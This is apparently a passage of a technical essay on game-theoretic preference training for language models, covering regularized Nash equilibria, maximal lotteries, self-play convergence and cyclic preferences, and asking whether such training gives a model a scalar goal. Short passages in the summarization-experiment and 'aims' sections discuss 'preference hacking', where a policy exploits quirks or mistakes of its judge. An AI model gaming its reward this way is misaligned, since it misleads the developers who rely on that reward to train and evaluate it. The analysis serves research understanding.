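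The reward is the response's chance of beating the policy, and it ranks A first, then C, then B. But the three responses still tie, at 0.495 each, once we subtract τ log[π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)], the penalty for giving a response more often than the reference policy does. This penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so any shift toward A increases A's penalty and breaks the tie.

The penalty also keeps the policy from always answering A. Always answering A would win 57.9 percent of comparisons with the equilibrium, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 3, or about 1.10. At τ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.549, which reduces the payoff from 0.579 to 0.030.

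By the strict definition, even this agent doesn't have a scalar goal, because a reward minus a KL penalty is not the expected value of any score. Suppose two responses have the same reward and the reference policy gives each half the time. The penalized objective ranks the even mix above either response alone because the mix incurs no penalty, whereas an agent that satisfied Independence would rank all three equally. One could still argue that the reward is the goal and the penalty only limits how far training pursues it. That seems fair, since ordinary RLHF, the standard example of training toward a score, needs the same allowance.

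### The ranking changes with the penalty

A more serious difficulty is that the reward depends on τ. These are the equilibria of the same game at several penalty weights, with each response's chance of beating the equilibrium policy:

| τ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
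| 1 | 0.366 | 0.308 | 0.326 | 0.591 | 0.419 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.280 | 0.326 | 0.579 | 0.407 | 0.483 |
| 0.2 | 0.441 | 0.206 | 0.354 | 0.547 | 0.394 | 0.503 |
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.125 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.445 | 0.513 |
| 0.01 | 0.306 | 0.134 | 0.560 | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| toward 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With a very large penalty, the policy stays very close to the reference policy, and the reward is each response's chance of beating the reference policy. IPO covers this case, in which the opponent is fixed in advance. As the penalty shrinks, the policy approaches the maximal lottery. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) states the general result that as the weight on the penalty goes to zero, any limit of regularized equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. If there are several maximal lotteries, the limit is the one with the smallest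 KL divergence from the reference policy, because π_τ never has a larger divergence than any maximal lottery.

Along the way the ranking changes from A, C, B to C, A, B. The reason lies in how A earns its score. The gap between A's and C's win rates against a policy π works out to

P(A ≻ π) − P(C ≻ π) = 0.7 π(B) − 0.1,

so A ranks above C exactly when the policy gives B more than one time in seven. A does well mainly by beating B. As the penalty falls, the policy gives B less often, and A has fewer easy wins. The switch comes at τ = 0.1/log 3, or about 0.091, where the policy gives A and C three times in seven each and B once.

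Halpern and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, where the reward is fixed, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) ranks responses in the order of their rewards. A weaker penalty makes the ratios more extreme but never reorders them. In the preference game, changing τ changes the opponent, and with it the reward, so the order can change. Two teams could train on the same judges from the same starting model with different values of τ, and an observer who inferred their models' goals would conclude that one model likes A best and the other likes C best.

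This dependence matters for work that treats the equilibrium score as a target in its own right. Kang defines the best response as the one most likely to beat π_τ. His learner repeatedly fits a preference model to the comparisons it has collected, computes that model's equilibrium, and uses it to collect the next comparison. If the true preferences are among a finite set of candidates, the learner's chance of picking a worse response than the best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The result assumes that τ and the reference policy are fixed. In this example, the learner would settle on A at τ = 0.1 and on C at τ = 0.08, and each of these usually loses to one of the other two responses.

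### What the penalty costs against rivals

The penalty also removes the guarantee that motivated the game-theoretic objective. Liu and colleagues stress that a regularized equilibrium no longer wins at least half the time against every rival. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call the resulting bias unavoidable. They measure it by a policy's losses to its strongest rival, which can always be a single response. At τ = 0.5 the strongest rival is A, which beats the regularized equilibrium about 58 percent of the time. A beats the reference policy 60 percent of the time, so by this measure training has achieved very little. At τ = 0.05 the strongest rival is C, which wins 51.3 percent of the time. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, write that a stronger penalty speeds up convergence,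 but to a point that is further from the equilibrium of the original game and may not reflect what people prefer.

A weaker guarantee does survive. Since π_τ is an equilibrium, no rival can get a payoff above 1/2 against it, and rearranging that condition gives

P(π' ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)].

So no policy that stays as close to the reference policy as π_τ does can beat π_τ more than half the time. In the example, always answering A beats π_τ only because it is much further from the reference policy.

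### Every such policy maximizes some reward

The equivalence with RLHF may look like evidence that game-theoretic training instils a goal after all. The trouble is that an equivalence of this kind is available for almost any policy. Take any policy π that gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce, and no others. Define

r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Then π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) is exactly π(y), so π is the unique optimum of RLHF with reward r. Language models usually meet the condition because they compute probabilities with a softmax, which is never exactly zero.

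Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this identity. As Liu and colleagues explain, the optimal policy implicitly encodes its reward, so DPO can skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy until the encoded reward fits the comparison data. But a policy encodes a reward whether or not anyone trained it to pursue anything, and even if it was trained to lose as many comparisons as possible. Suppose we make up a policy that gives A 20 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 30 percent. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.5, it is optimal for rewards of −0.255, 0.203 and −0.053. It is equally optimal for rewards twice as large with τ = 1.

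At the regularized equilibrium, each response's reward equals, up to a constant, its chance of beating the policy. We can measure that chance separately, so the reward isn't just read off the policy's probabilities. The made-up policy fails this condition. Its rewards rank B first, then C, then A, but the responses' actual win rates against it are 0.67 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.42 for C. The equilibrium equation therefore puts a substantive constraint on how the policy relates to the judges. But because the win rates are against the policy itself, the equation doesn't show that the policy has a goal that would stay the same in other circumstances.

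### Predictions that could fail

The claim that a policy has a scalar goal is more informative if the reward inferred in one situation also predicts behaviour in another. A reasonable test would vary the penalty, the available responses and the rival. For each change, the table compares the behaviour predicted by the rewards from the equilibrium at τ = 0.5 (0.579 for A, 0.407 for B and 0.483 for C) with optimal play in the preference game.

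| Change | Prediction from the old reward | Result in the preference game |
|---|---|---|
| Lower τ to 0.05 | A 0.848, B 0.027, C 0.125 | A 0.383, B 0.125, C 0.491 |
| Remove B from the menu | A 0.548, C 0.452 | A 0.450, C 0.550 |
| Face a rival that always answers C | A 0.395, B 0.280, C 0.326 | A 0.247, B 0.451, C 0.302 |

All three predictions rank the wrong response first. An agent that values A most should answer A nearly all the time when the penalty is lowered, but the new equilibrium favours C. Removing B should leave the odds between A and C unchanged, because each keeps its reward. In the game, however, removing B leaves A facing only C, which usually beats it, so the equilibrium favours C. Against a rival that always answers C, the best reply shifts toward B, which the old reward ranks last.

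These menu test results assume that developers retrain the model after the change. If they only block B in the finished model and rescale the other two probabilities, the model will answer A 54.8 percent of the time, just as the old reward predicts. That match is not evidence about goals, because rescaling preserves the odds between A and C for any policy. The test also doesn't neatly separate the two families of training methods. A reward model will pass if developers fit it once and then freeze it. If they refit it to comparisons between A and C alone, it will rank C above A, although the fit to all three pairs ranked A first.

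A preference game can pass the tests. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the responses' win rates have the same order at every penalty, on every menu and against every rival. If the payoff is also log-odds, the Bradley–Terry scores predict the whole policy in all three tests.

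## What does the training process reward at each step?

We can solve a preference game by hand when it has only three responses, but a language model can write far too many texts for that, so developers have to approach the equilibrium through many small updates. The model's parameters change only in response to the rewards in those updates, so any goal the training instils has to come from those rewards.

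### One update

Munos and colleagues build each update from these steps:

1. The current policy π writes a response y to a prompt.
2. An opponent policy π' writes a response y' to the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y').
4. The reward for y is this estimate minus 1/2, minus the KL charge τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].
5. The optimizer makes y more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

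Subtracting 1/2 makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. Suppose the policy answers A in the running example. If the opponent answers B, the reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 before the KL penalty, and A becomes more likely. If the opponent answers C, the reward is −0.1, and A becomes less likely.

Each training step is ordinary reinforcement learning with one number per response. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) shows that its game-theoretic method and its version of RLHF share the same optimization process. They differ only in the reward, which stays fixed in RLHF but changes with the policy in the game-theoretic method. If developers froze the opponent at any point and kept training, the policy would move toward the best reply to that opponent, and the score against that opponent would describe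 the policy's objective exactly.

### Who the opponent is

Methods differ mainly in where y' comes from. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and training has moved the policy to 60 percent A, 10 percent B and 30 percent C. The table shows the average reward for each response, excluding the KL penalty.

| Opponent | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Best response | +0.100 | −0.067 | −0.033 |
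| Current policy | Self-play, online IPO | +0.010 | −0.180 | +0.040 |
| Geometric mix of the two, half and half | Nash-MD | +0.044 | −0.122 | +0.009 |
| Average of the two policies | Fictitious play | +0.055 | −0.123 | +0.003 |

A gets the highest reward against the starting model, but C gets the highest reward against the current policy, which answers A too often. Training can therefore push the same policy in opposite directions depending on the opponent, even with the same preference model as judge.

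In self-play, the policy competes against a copy of itself, so P(π ≻ π) = 1/2 and its average reward before the KL penalty is always zero. In standard RLHF the average reward usually rises as training succeeds, but in self-play it can't, because the opponent improves equally fast.

Online IPO uses the IPO loss described earlier, but draws both responses from the current policy instead of from a fixed dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that its average update is identical to the self-play update, so the regularized equilibrium is the only policy at which it can come to rest. Sampling from the current policy isn't enough to ensure this, because the same paper shows that an online version of DPO has a different resting point whenever there are two responses and judges don't split evenly between them.

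Nash-MD, the main algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, uses a geometric mix as the opponent:

π'(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β.

Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 gives training against the starting model. Mixing the current and starting models over whole responses is impractical, so the training process mixes their probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word).

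In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player responds to the average of all past policies. Munos and colleagues approximate that average with Nash-EMA, where the opponent is a network whose parameters are a moving average of the trained network's parameters. But this opponent doesn't necessarily behave like the average of the past policies.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose self-play starts from equal probabilities with no KL penalty. A scores best at first, mostly by beating B, so A becomes more common and B rarer. A then wins less often, and C, which beats A, starts to gain. Once C is common, B gains by beating C, and then A gains by beating B.

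If the steps are very small, the policy returns to its starting point and repeats the same loop. A's share moves between about 10 and 55 percent, B's between 2 and 39, and C's between 31 and 81. The maximal lottery (29 percent A, 14 percent B and 57 percent C) lies inside this loop, but the policy gets no closer to it from one loop to the next.

The reason is that the maximal lottery π* wins exactly half the time against every mix of A, B and C. Let each step multiply a response's probability by exp(η · reward), where η is the learning rate, and then divide by a number Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence KL(π* ‖ π) changes by

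log Z − η · (average reward of π* against π).

The second term is zero. Z is the current policy's average of exp(η · reward). The policy's average reward is zero and the exponential function curves upward, so Z is at least 1. Each step of finite size therefore moves the policy further from the maximal lottery, unless it is already there. As η shrinks, this drift disappears and the policy's path becomes a closed loop.

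The average policy over a full circuit equals the maximal lottery. Each response ends with the probability it started with, so its rewards over the circuit must cancel out. It therefore ties against the average policy, and a policy that ties with every response is a maximal lottery. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that when a single policy plays against itself with a suitable learning rule, its average approaches a maximal lottery. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) builds on a simpler process that Brandl and Brandt devised, in which an urn holds balls labelled with the options. Someone repeatedly draws two balls, asks a random voter to compare them, and gives the losing ball the winner's label. With occasional random relabelling, and under some technical conditions, the average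 contents of the urn approach a maximal lottery.

### Getting the final policy to converge

An average of thousands of past language models is impractical because developers would have to store and run all of them. Developers instead need last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

The KL penalty helps because it keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference policy. With small enough steps, the loop becomes an inward spiral that ends at the regularized equilibrium π_τ. In the idealized version of Nash-MD, each step first moves the policy slightly toward the reference policy,

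π_mix(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then raises the probability of responses that beat this mix:

π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Munos and colleagues prove that every such step satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term is the progress from the pull inward, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. With a constant learning rate, the error terms add up to a floor of 2η/τ below which the bound can't go. The learning rate therefore has to fall over time. Setting it to 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t gives, after T steps,

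KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

For τ = 0.5 the bound is 32/(T+1), so about 3,200 steps guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. The bound is much weaker when the penalty is small. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps in their summarization experiment, which gives a bound of 12.5. Two policies with a divergence that large can have almost no responses in common. The theorem also assumes exact updates and a separately adjustable probability for every response, so we can infer very little from it about how close the trained models came to equilibrium.

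Munos and colleagues did not expect plain self-play to have last-iterate convergence, but Lang and colleagues prove that it can in the penalized game if the steps are chosen carefully. Their bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but it gets worse as the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response falls, and for a language model that probability is tiny.

Newer methods converge faster or under weaker conditions. The extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues takes a trial step using win rates against the current policy, then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy, which corrects for the opponent's movement. With exact updates, the error shrinks by a constant factor each time, so halving it always takes the same number of additional steps, whereas under the Nash-MD bound, halving the error requires doubling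 the total number of steps. Noise in the updates leaves a residual error but doesn't slow convergence.

Chen and colleagues get a similar rate without a penalty if some maximal lottery gives every possible response a positive probability. That condition holds for A, B and C, but it is implausible for a language model because every possible response, including gibberish, would have to tie with the lottery.

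Most of these proofs treat probabilities as if training could adjust each one separately. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) instead study policies whose probabilities all depend on shared parameters, as in a neural network. Their proof that self-play converges requires a strong enough KL penalty, because the best reply changes as the policy does. Their proximal-point method removes this requirement by adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The practical version, Nash Prox, measures this second penalty from a slowly updated average of the policy. The proofs still need technical assumptions that large networks may not meet.

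Work from 2026 mostly extends the same approach. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply it to image generators. They warn that jumping straight to the best reply at each step can be unstable, so they too penalize distance from the previous policy. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that last-iterate convergence requires cautious updates. Horwitz and colleagues change the reward itself. They point out that the average win rate, which earlier methods all optimize, can hide rare but serious failures, so they use a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Self-play with this measure still reaches an equilibrium, though a different one.

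### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on one task, summarizing Reddit posts. They started with a small language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and trained a three-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with human raters on about 78 percent of test pairs, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size. They then trained each policy for 10,000 steps.

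To compare the results, they asked a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, which of two summaries was better. Each win rate rests on 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. These are the win rates of the policy in each row, in percent:

| Policy | vs. starting model | vs. self-play | vs. Nash-MD (β = 0.125) | vs. RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against starting model | 94.3 | 21.1 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
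| Self-play | 98.3 | – | 40.8 | 48.9 |
| Nash-MD (β = 0.125) | 98.2 | 59.2 | – | 59.8 |
| RLHF | 99.0 | 51.1 | 40.2 | – |

The policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any trained policy. The Nash-MD policy beat the starting model 98.2 percent of the time and beat the first policy in 83.7 percent of direct comparisons.

Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy may have exploited quirks of the preference model that PaLM 2 doesn't share. Their figures count against this as the main explanation. When the training preference model was the judge and the KL penalty was included, the policy scored 93.3 percent against the starting model and Nash-MD scored 98.6 percent, so the policy did worse than Nash-MD on the quantity it was trained to maximize. A more likely reason is that nearly any decent summary beats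 a weak opponent, so the rewards barely separate good summaries from better ones. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a developer can't infer a policy's goal, or even its main skill, directly from its reward.

The comparison with RLHF is less informative because RLHF used a different kind of learned judge and a different penalty weight. Munos and colleagues also say they didn't intend to show that one approach is superior.

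The full table compares 14 policies. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beats all 13 others. Only two sets of three policies form a cycle. In one, RLHF beats self-play 51.1 percent of the time, self-play beats Nash-MD with β = 0.5 50.1 percent of the time, and that policy beats RLHF 50.1 percent of the time. In the other, RLHF beats self-play, self-play beats one of the averaged Nash-EMA policies, and that policy beats RLHF, with win rates of 51.0 to 51.2 percent. Both cycles include RLHF's win over self-play, and all five win rates involved are within the margin of error of 50 percent. Comparisons by the preference model used in training contain no cycles.

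So there is no good evidence of cycles among these policies. But the win rates are averages over many posts, and cycles on individual posts could cancel out. The table also compares policies with one another and does not test whether any one policy has cyclic preferences.

### Comparing whole interactions

The same training works when a judge can only assess a long interaction as a whole. Swamy and colleagues have the policy produce several trajectories, which are complete records of what it did. A judge compares them in pairs, and each trajectory's reward is its win rate against the others. The algorithm then divides that reward equally among the trajectory's steps. Dividing it equally doesn't change which policy is best, but the reward for a step doesn't measure whether that step was good.

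In one of their experiments, self-play cycled during training. A simulated four-legged robot moves on a plane divided into wedges around a centre point. Within a wedge, the judge prefers runs that end further from the centre. Between neighbouring wedges, a run that ends in one loses to a run that ends in the next one round, so no direction is best. During training, the robot's end point swept round in full circles, so its average behaviour matched the equilibrium even though the policy at any moment favoured some direction. In a simpler test with three options and cyclic preferences, the method found the maximal lottery almost exactly, whereas a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on one option.

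Lang and colleagues apply the idea to conversations. In their example, a seller's high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but makes sense as part of a plan. Their method trains a second network to estimate, at each turn, the chance that the finished conversation will beat one by the opponent, minus the expected KL penalty. The training system therefore scores every turn, even though the judge doesn't need to.

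In one experiment, a model learned to play a teacher whose student preferred to learn in a particular way. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the finished lessons and chose those from the game-theoretic method over those from multi-turn RLHF 71 percent of the time when the teacher model had 770 million parameters, and 86 percent when it had three billion. In a wider comparison judged by a smaller model, all eight methods could be ranked in a single order without cycles.

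In a second task, the model played a car dealer, and sale prices determined the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. The game-theoretic method, trained on a learned preference model, reached an average price score of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF with a learned reward model. A standard reinforcement learning agent with direct access to the prices scored 58.4. When comparisons are based on a single score, training on them can therefore produce a policy that behaves much like a maximizer of that score.

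### Use in released models

These experiments used research models, most of them small by current standards. They don't show whether any company has used a game-theoretic objective for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Developers often publish few details of their fine-tuning, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none has.

How often developers collect new comparisons may also matter more than what they call the method. Swamy and colleagues note that standard RLHF may approximate self-play on average if developers keep collecting comparisons between the current policy's responses and updating the reward model on them. A company could therefore train a policy against a changing opponent without describing its method as a game.

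### Aims that fit the rewards

A model trained with these rewards might learn to pursue any of several things, or nothing. The win rates measured in the experiments above can't distinguish between these possibilities.

One goal the model might learn is to please the judge, which is the preference model that compares answers. The opponent changes throughout training but the judge usually stays the same, so a model that learned which answers the judge prefers could do well against every opponent. This goal would also explain a model that exploited the judge's mistakes. But it doesn't specify a scalar goal if the judge's preferences are cyclic. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer pleases it most, because whether it prefers an answer depends on the alternative.

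Another possible aim is to beat one's own typical answer. This almost literally describes self-play, in which a response earns a positive reward if it is better than what the policy usually writes. The target would rise as the policy improved. At the maximal lottery, where all the policy's responses tie, this aim would no longer favour any of them. Under Nash-MD the aim would be slightly different, to beat a blend of the policy's current and original behaviour.

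During a standard update, the policy receives only the prompt and doesn't observe the judge or the opponent. The reward affects it by changing its parameters. To acquire either aim, a model would have to form some representation of how its answers are compared, perhaps from what it learned about AI training during pretraining.

The remaining possibility is that the policy has no explicit aim. Updates make winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely, which could just build up a large set of habits. The convergence proofs show that such updates are enough in principle to reach the regularized equilibrium. In the idealized version of Nash-MD, the policy reaches it despite being only a table of probabilities, with no representation of a judge, an opponent or a goal. A large network has to generalize to new prompts, and an internal aim might help, but neither the rewards nor the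 equilibrium requires one.

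## What nontransitive structure remains, and what behaviour would reveal it?

A trained policy may have no internal aim, but the objective that shaped it still has a definite structure, and that structure can contain cycles. The easiest way to see them is to change the menu, the set of responses on offer. When a menu has only two responses, the maximal lottery always gives the one that wins more comparisons. In the running example, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6, the objective selects

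- A from {A, B}
- B from {B, C}
- C from {C, A}
- a mix of 2/7 A, 1/7 B and 4/7 C from all three.

No single score can rank the responses this way. A score that tied all three would permit these choices but wouldn't explain them, because an agent indifferent between A and B has no reason to pick A every time.

The objective never selects B from {A, B}, but once C is available it selects B one time in seven. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, call a voting rule regular if adding an option never raises the probability of an existing option. They study elections in which options arrive one at a time and rejection is final. A regular rule can work under those conditions because it never needs to bring back a rejected option. The maximal lottery does need to, and a committee using it that saw A and B first would discard B and be unable to recover it when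 C arrived.

A violation of regularity also rules out a more flexible kind of scalar goal, in which an agent has several scores, draws one at random before each choice, and picks the best response under it, with a fixed way of breaking ties. This agent is regular because adding a response never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. A policy trained by ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward and a KL penalty is also regular, because a new response leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. Neither could produce the jump in B's probability from 0 to 1/7.

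### A utility for pairs of lotteries

Peter Fishburn developed a theory in the 1980s that describes all four choices with one function. Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility gives a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries p and q, instead of one number to each lottery. As Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, defines it, φ has three properties:

- φ(p, q) is positive exactly when the agent prefers p to q.
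- φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), which makes it skew-symmetric.
- φ is linear in each argument, so its value for a mix is the weighted average of its values for the parts.

In the preference game, φ(p, q) = 2P(p ≻ q) − 1 is the margin by which p beats q. This gives φ(A, B) = 0.8, φ(B, C) = 0.4 and φ(C, A) = 0.2. Because φ is linear in each argument, these values determine it for every mix of A, B and C.

Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). Fishburn proves that preferences have an SSB utility if and only if they satisfy Continuity, Convexity and Symmetry. They need not satisfy Transitivity or Independence. Continuity is close to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of that name. Convexity requires, among other things, that an agent who prefers p to both q and r also prefers p to any mix of q and r. Symmetry is a technical condition that roughly makes the strength of a preference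 for p over q equal and opposite to that for q over p. Adding Transitivity gives weighted utility, in which the agent ranks lotteries by a ratio of two expected values. Adding Independence as well gives expected utility.

The running example shows how Independence fails. The agent prefers A to B. If each is mixed into a lottery that gives C two thirds of the time, Independence requires the lottery with A to be at least as good as the lottery with B, but the lottery with A wins only 47.8 percent of the time. The two lotteries are drawn separately, so the shared chance of C doesn't cancel. A often meets C and loses, while B often meets C and wins.

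An agent with cyclic preferences cannot choose a most-preferred response from the full menu if it can only pick A, B or C, because it prefers some other response to each of them. If it can also choose lotteries over them, the minimax theorem guarantees a lottery p* with φ(p*, q) ≥ 0 for every q, so the agent prefers nothing to p*. Fishburn credits Germain Kreweras with proving this for SSB utilities in 1961. In the running example, p* is the maximal lottery.

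Fishburn shows that in a cycle of three, the balanced lottery p* is exactly as good as every other lottery over the same three outcomes, so it is both the most and the least preferred. The agent is indifferent between p* and A, and between p* and C, yet it prefers C to A. This couldn't happen under expected utility, where indifference is transitive.

SSB utility also singles out the maximal lottery, because every other lottery is beaten by some alternative. The fixed-opponent score can't, since it gives every mix of A, B and C the same value. The function φ stays the same on every menu, whereas a score that reproduced the choices would have to change each time developers added or removed a response.

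### Orderly choice without a ranking

Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that choices without a ranking behind them need not be erratic. They use two standard requirements for consistent choice. Contraction consistency means that an agent that chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from any smaller version of the menu that still contains it. Expansion consistency means that an agent that chooses an option from each of two menus also chooses it from the combined menu.

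When menus are finite lists without mixing, the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that an agent meets both requirements only if it always picks the best options under some preference relation. On finite lists this relation can't contain cycles, because a menu consisting of a cycle would have no best option. Brandl and Brandt instead consider menus that include every mix of their options. They prove that an agent meets both requirements if and only if it picks the best options under a continuous and convex preference relation. That relation may be cyclic. (The proof assumes that choices don't jump abruptly as menus change, and that from the mixes of just two options, the agent picks one option or is content with every mix.)

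Their worked example concerns 100 delegates who must divide a national budget. Four parties propose allocations to education, transport, health and the military. The delegates rank the proposals as follows:

| Delegates | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | A | C | D |
| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

Budget A beats budget B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. A and C each beat D by 90 to 10, but D beats B by 55 to 45. Because the options are budgets, a mix can be a compromise between them instead of a random choice among them. The most-preferred mix is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, which spends 25 percent on education, 26.7 percent on transport, 30 percent on health and 18.3 percent on the military.

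If D's party withdraws its proposal, the outcome stays the same, as contraction consistency requires. Now suppose a fifth proposal, E, appears. If the delegates would also choose this mix from A, B, C and E, expansion consistency requires them to choose it from all five.

Removing a proposal that has weight in the mix can change the other shares sharply. Without A, the other three form a cycle of their own, and the best mix becomes 80 percent B, 10 percent C and 10 percent D. B previously had a sixth and D had no share. This doesn't violate contraction consistency, which requires the choice to stay the same only if the chosen mix is still available, and the old mix included A. Choices can therefore depend heavily on the menu and still meet the requirement.

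Some stronger requirements force a ranking. Brandl and Brandt mention Arrow's choice axiom, which implies that if an agent is willing to choose either of two options from a small menu, it must accept both or neither from a larger menu that contains the small one. The A, B, C agent breaks this rule. If it can choose only A, the maximal lottery or mixes of the two, it is indifferent between them. If B and C are also available, it still accepts the maximal lottery but rejects A. Whether this is irrational depends on whether an agent may reject A because C has become available, and assuming that it may not is close to assuming the ranking.

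Giving up the ranking also lets a group combine its members' preferences more fairly. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking makes one person a dictator if it meets two mild conditions. The group must respect unanimous preferences, and its preference between two options must not depend on how people feel about other options. Brandl and Brandt show that if the group can randomize between options and its preferences needn't be transitive, one rule that treats everyone equally meets both conditions. The rule compares lotteries by their majority margins, and its most-preferred lotteries are the maximal lotteries. The result assumes that each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the option they like better, regardless of how much better they like it.

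### How much of the preference is a cycle

A set of pairwise preferences needn't be all score or all cycle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split any set of margins into a part that scores can carry and a leftover that runs in circles. They choose the scores whose differences come closest to the margins, measured by the sum of squared errors. When the data cover every pair equally, each response's best score is its average margin, so the order is the Borda order. For A, B and C this gives

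- A: (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.200
- B: (0.4 − 0.8)/3 = −0.133
- C: (0.2 − 0.4)/3 = −0.067

| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| B over C | 0.400 | −0.067 | 0.467 |
| C over A | 0.200 | −0.267 | 0.467 |

The part of the margins that the scores don't explain is a cycle in which each option beats the next by the same amount, and it accounts for 78 percent of the sum of squared margins. Jiang and colleagues use the size of this remainder to judge how reliable the ranking is. If it is small, the scores summarize the comparisons well, and if it is large, no ranking does. Here the scores, like the Bradley–Terry fit, predict the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

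Cycles can also be confined to close competitors. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A language model's judges might likewise agree that any competent answer beats gibberish, but have cyclic preferences among the competent answers. A policy trained on their choices would look like a score maximizer in tests that used only easy comparisons.

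A leftover cycle doesn't always produce a preference cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows that with three options, preferences become cyclic only when the leftover is large enough to overturn the scores on every pair where the two disagree. In the running example, the scores favour A over C by 0.267, so the leftover must exceed 0.267 for C to beat A. If it were 0.2 on each pair, A would beat B by 0.533, B would beat C by 0.133, and A would beat C by 0.067. This ranking is consistent and puts A first, so the maximal lottery would always give A. The scores would still misorder B and C, and preferences between mixes would still violate Independence, but the policy's answers would reveal neither problem.

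As the number of responses K grows, the cyclic part of the preference margins needs many more numbers to describe than the score part. Singh and Davidov count K − 1 independent numbers in the score part and (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 in the cyclic part. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and describing their margins takes 9 numbers for the scores and 36 for the cycles. Real margins might need few of those 36, but scores fit perfectly only if all 36 are zero, which would be a strong regularity.

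The split depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the same example has scores of 0.60 for A, −0.45 for B and −0.15 for C, and a leftover of 1.15 on each pair. The leftover can also be zero on one scale but not on the other. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with odds of 9 to 1, 7 to 3 and 21 to 1, the log-odds have no leftover, but the margins have one of about 0.097. A leftover in the margins can therefore appear even when the judges have a consistent score for every response. A preference cycle always produces a leftover on both scales, because no scores can reproduce it.

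In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the log-odds version into a preference model for training language models. The network produces an ordinary reward and a list of numbers for each response, then uses the lists to compute a cyclic term for each pair. Earlier models used only the lists. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list length, some cycles are too complex for such a model to also represent a response that beats every member of the cycle. Adding a separate reward removes this limitation. Training starts with the reward and gradually introduces the cyclic term. Researchers could use this design to train one policy with the cyclic term and another without it, and check which differences in behaviour the term causes.

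### One policy makes one choice per prompt

For each prompt, a policy has one distribution over a single menu that contains every possible response. Nobody trains it to choose separately from {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}. The cyclic choices from those menus come from three separate solutions of the game. If developers trained a model on each menu, the first would always answer A, the second B and the third C, and each could have a scalar goal. The cycle appears only when someone compares the three models, so it may be a property of the judges and the training process rather than of any resulting model.

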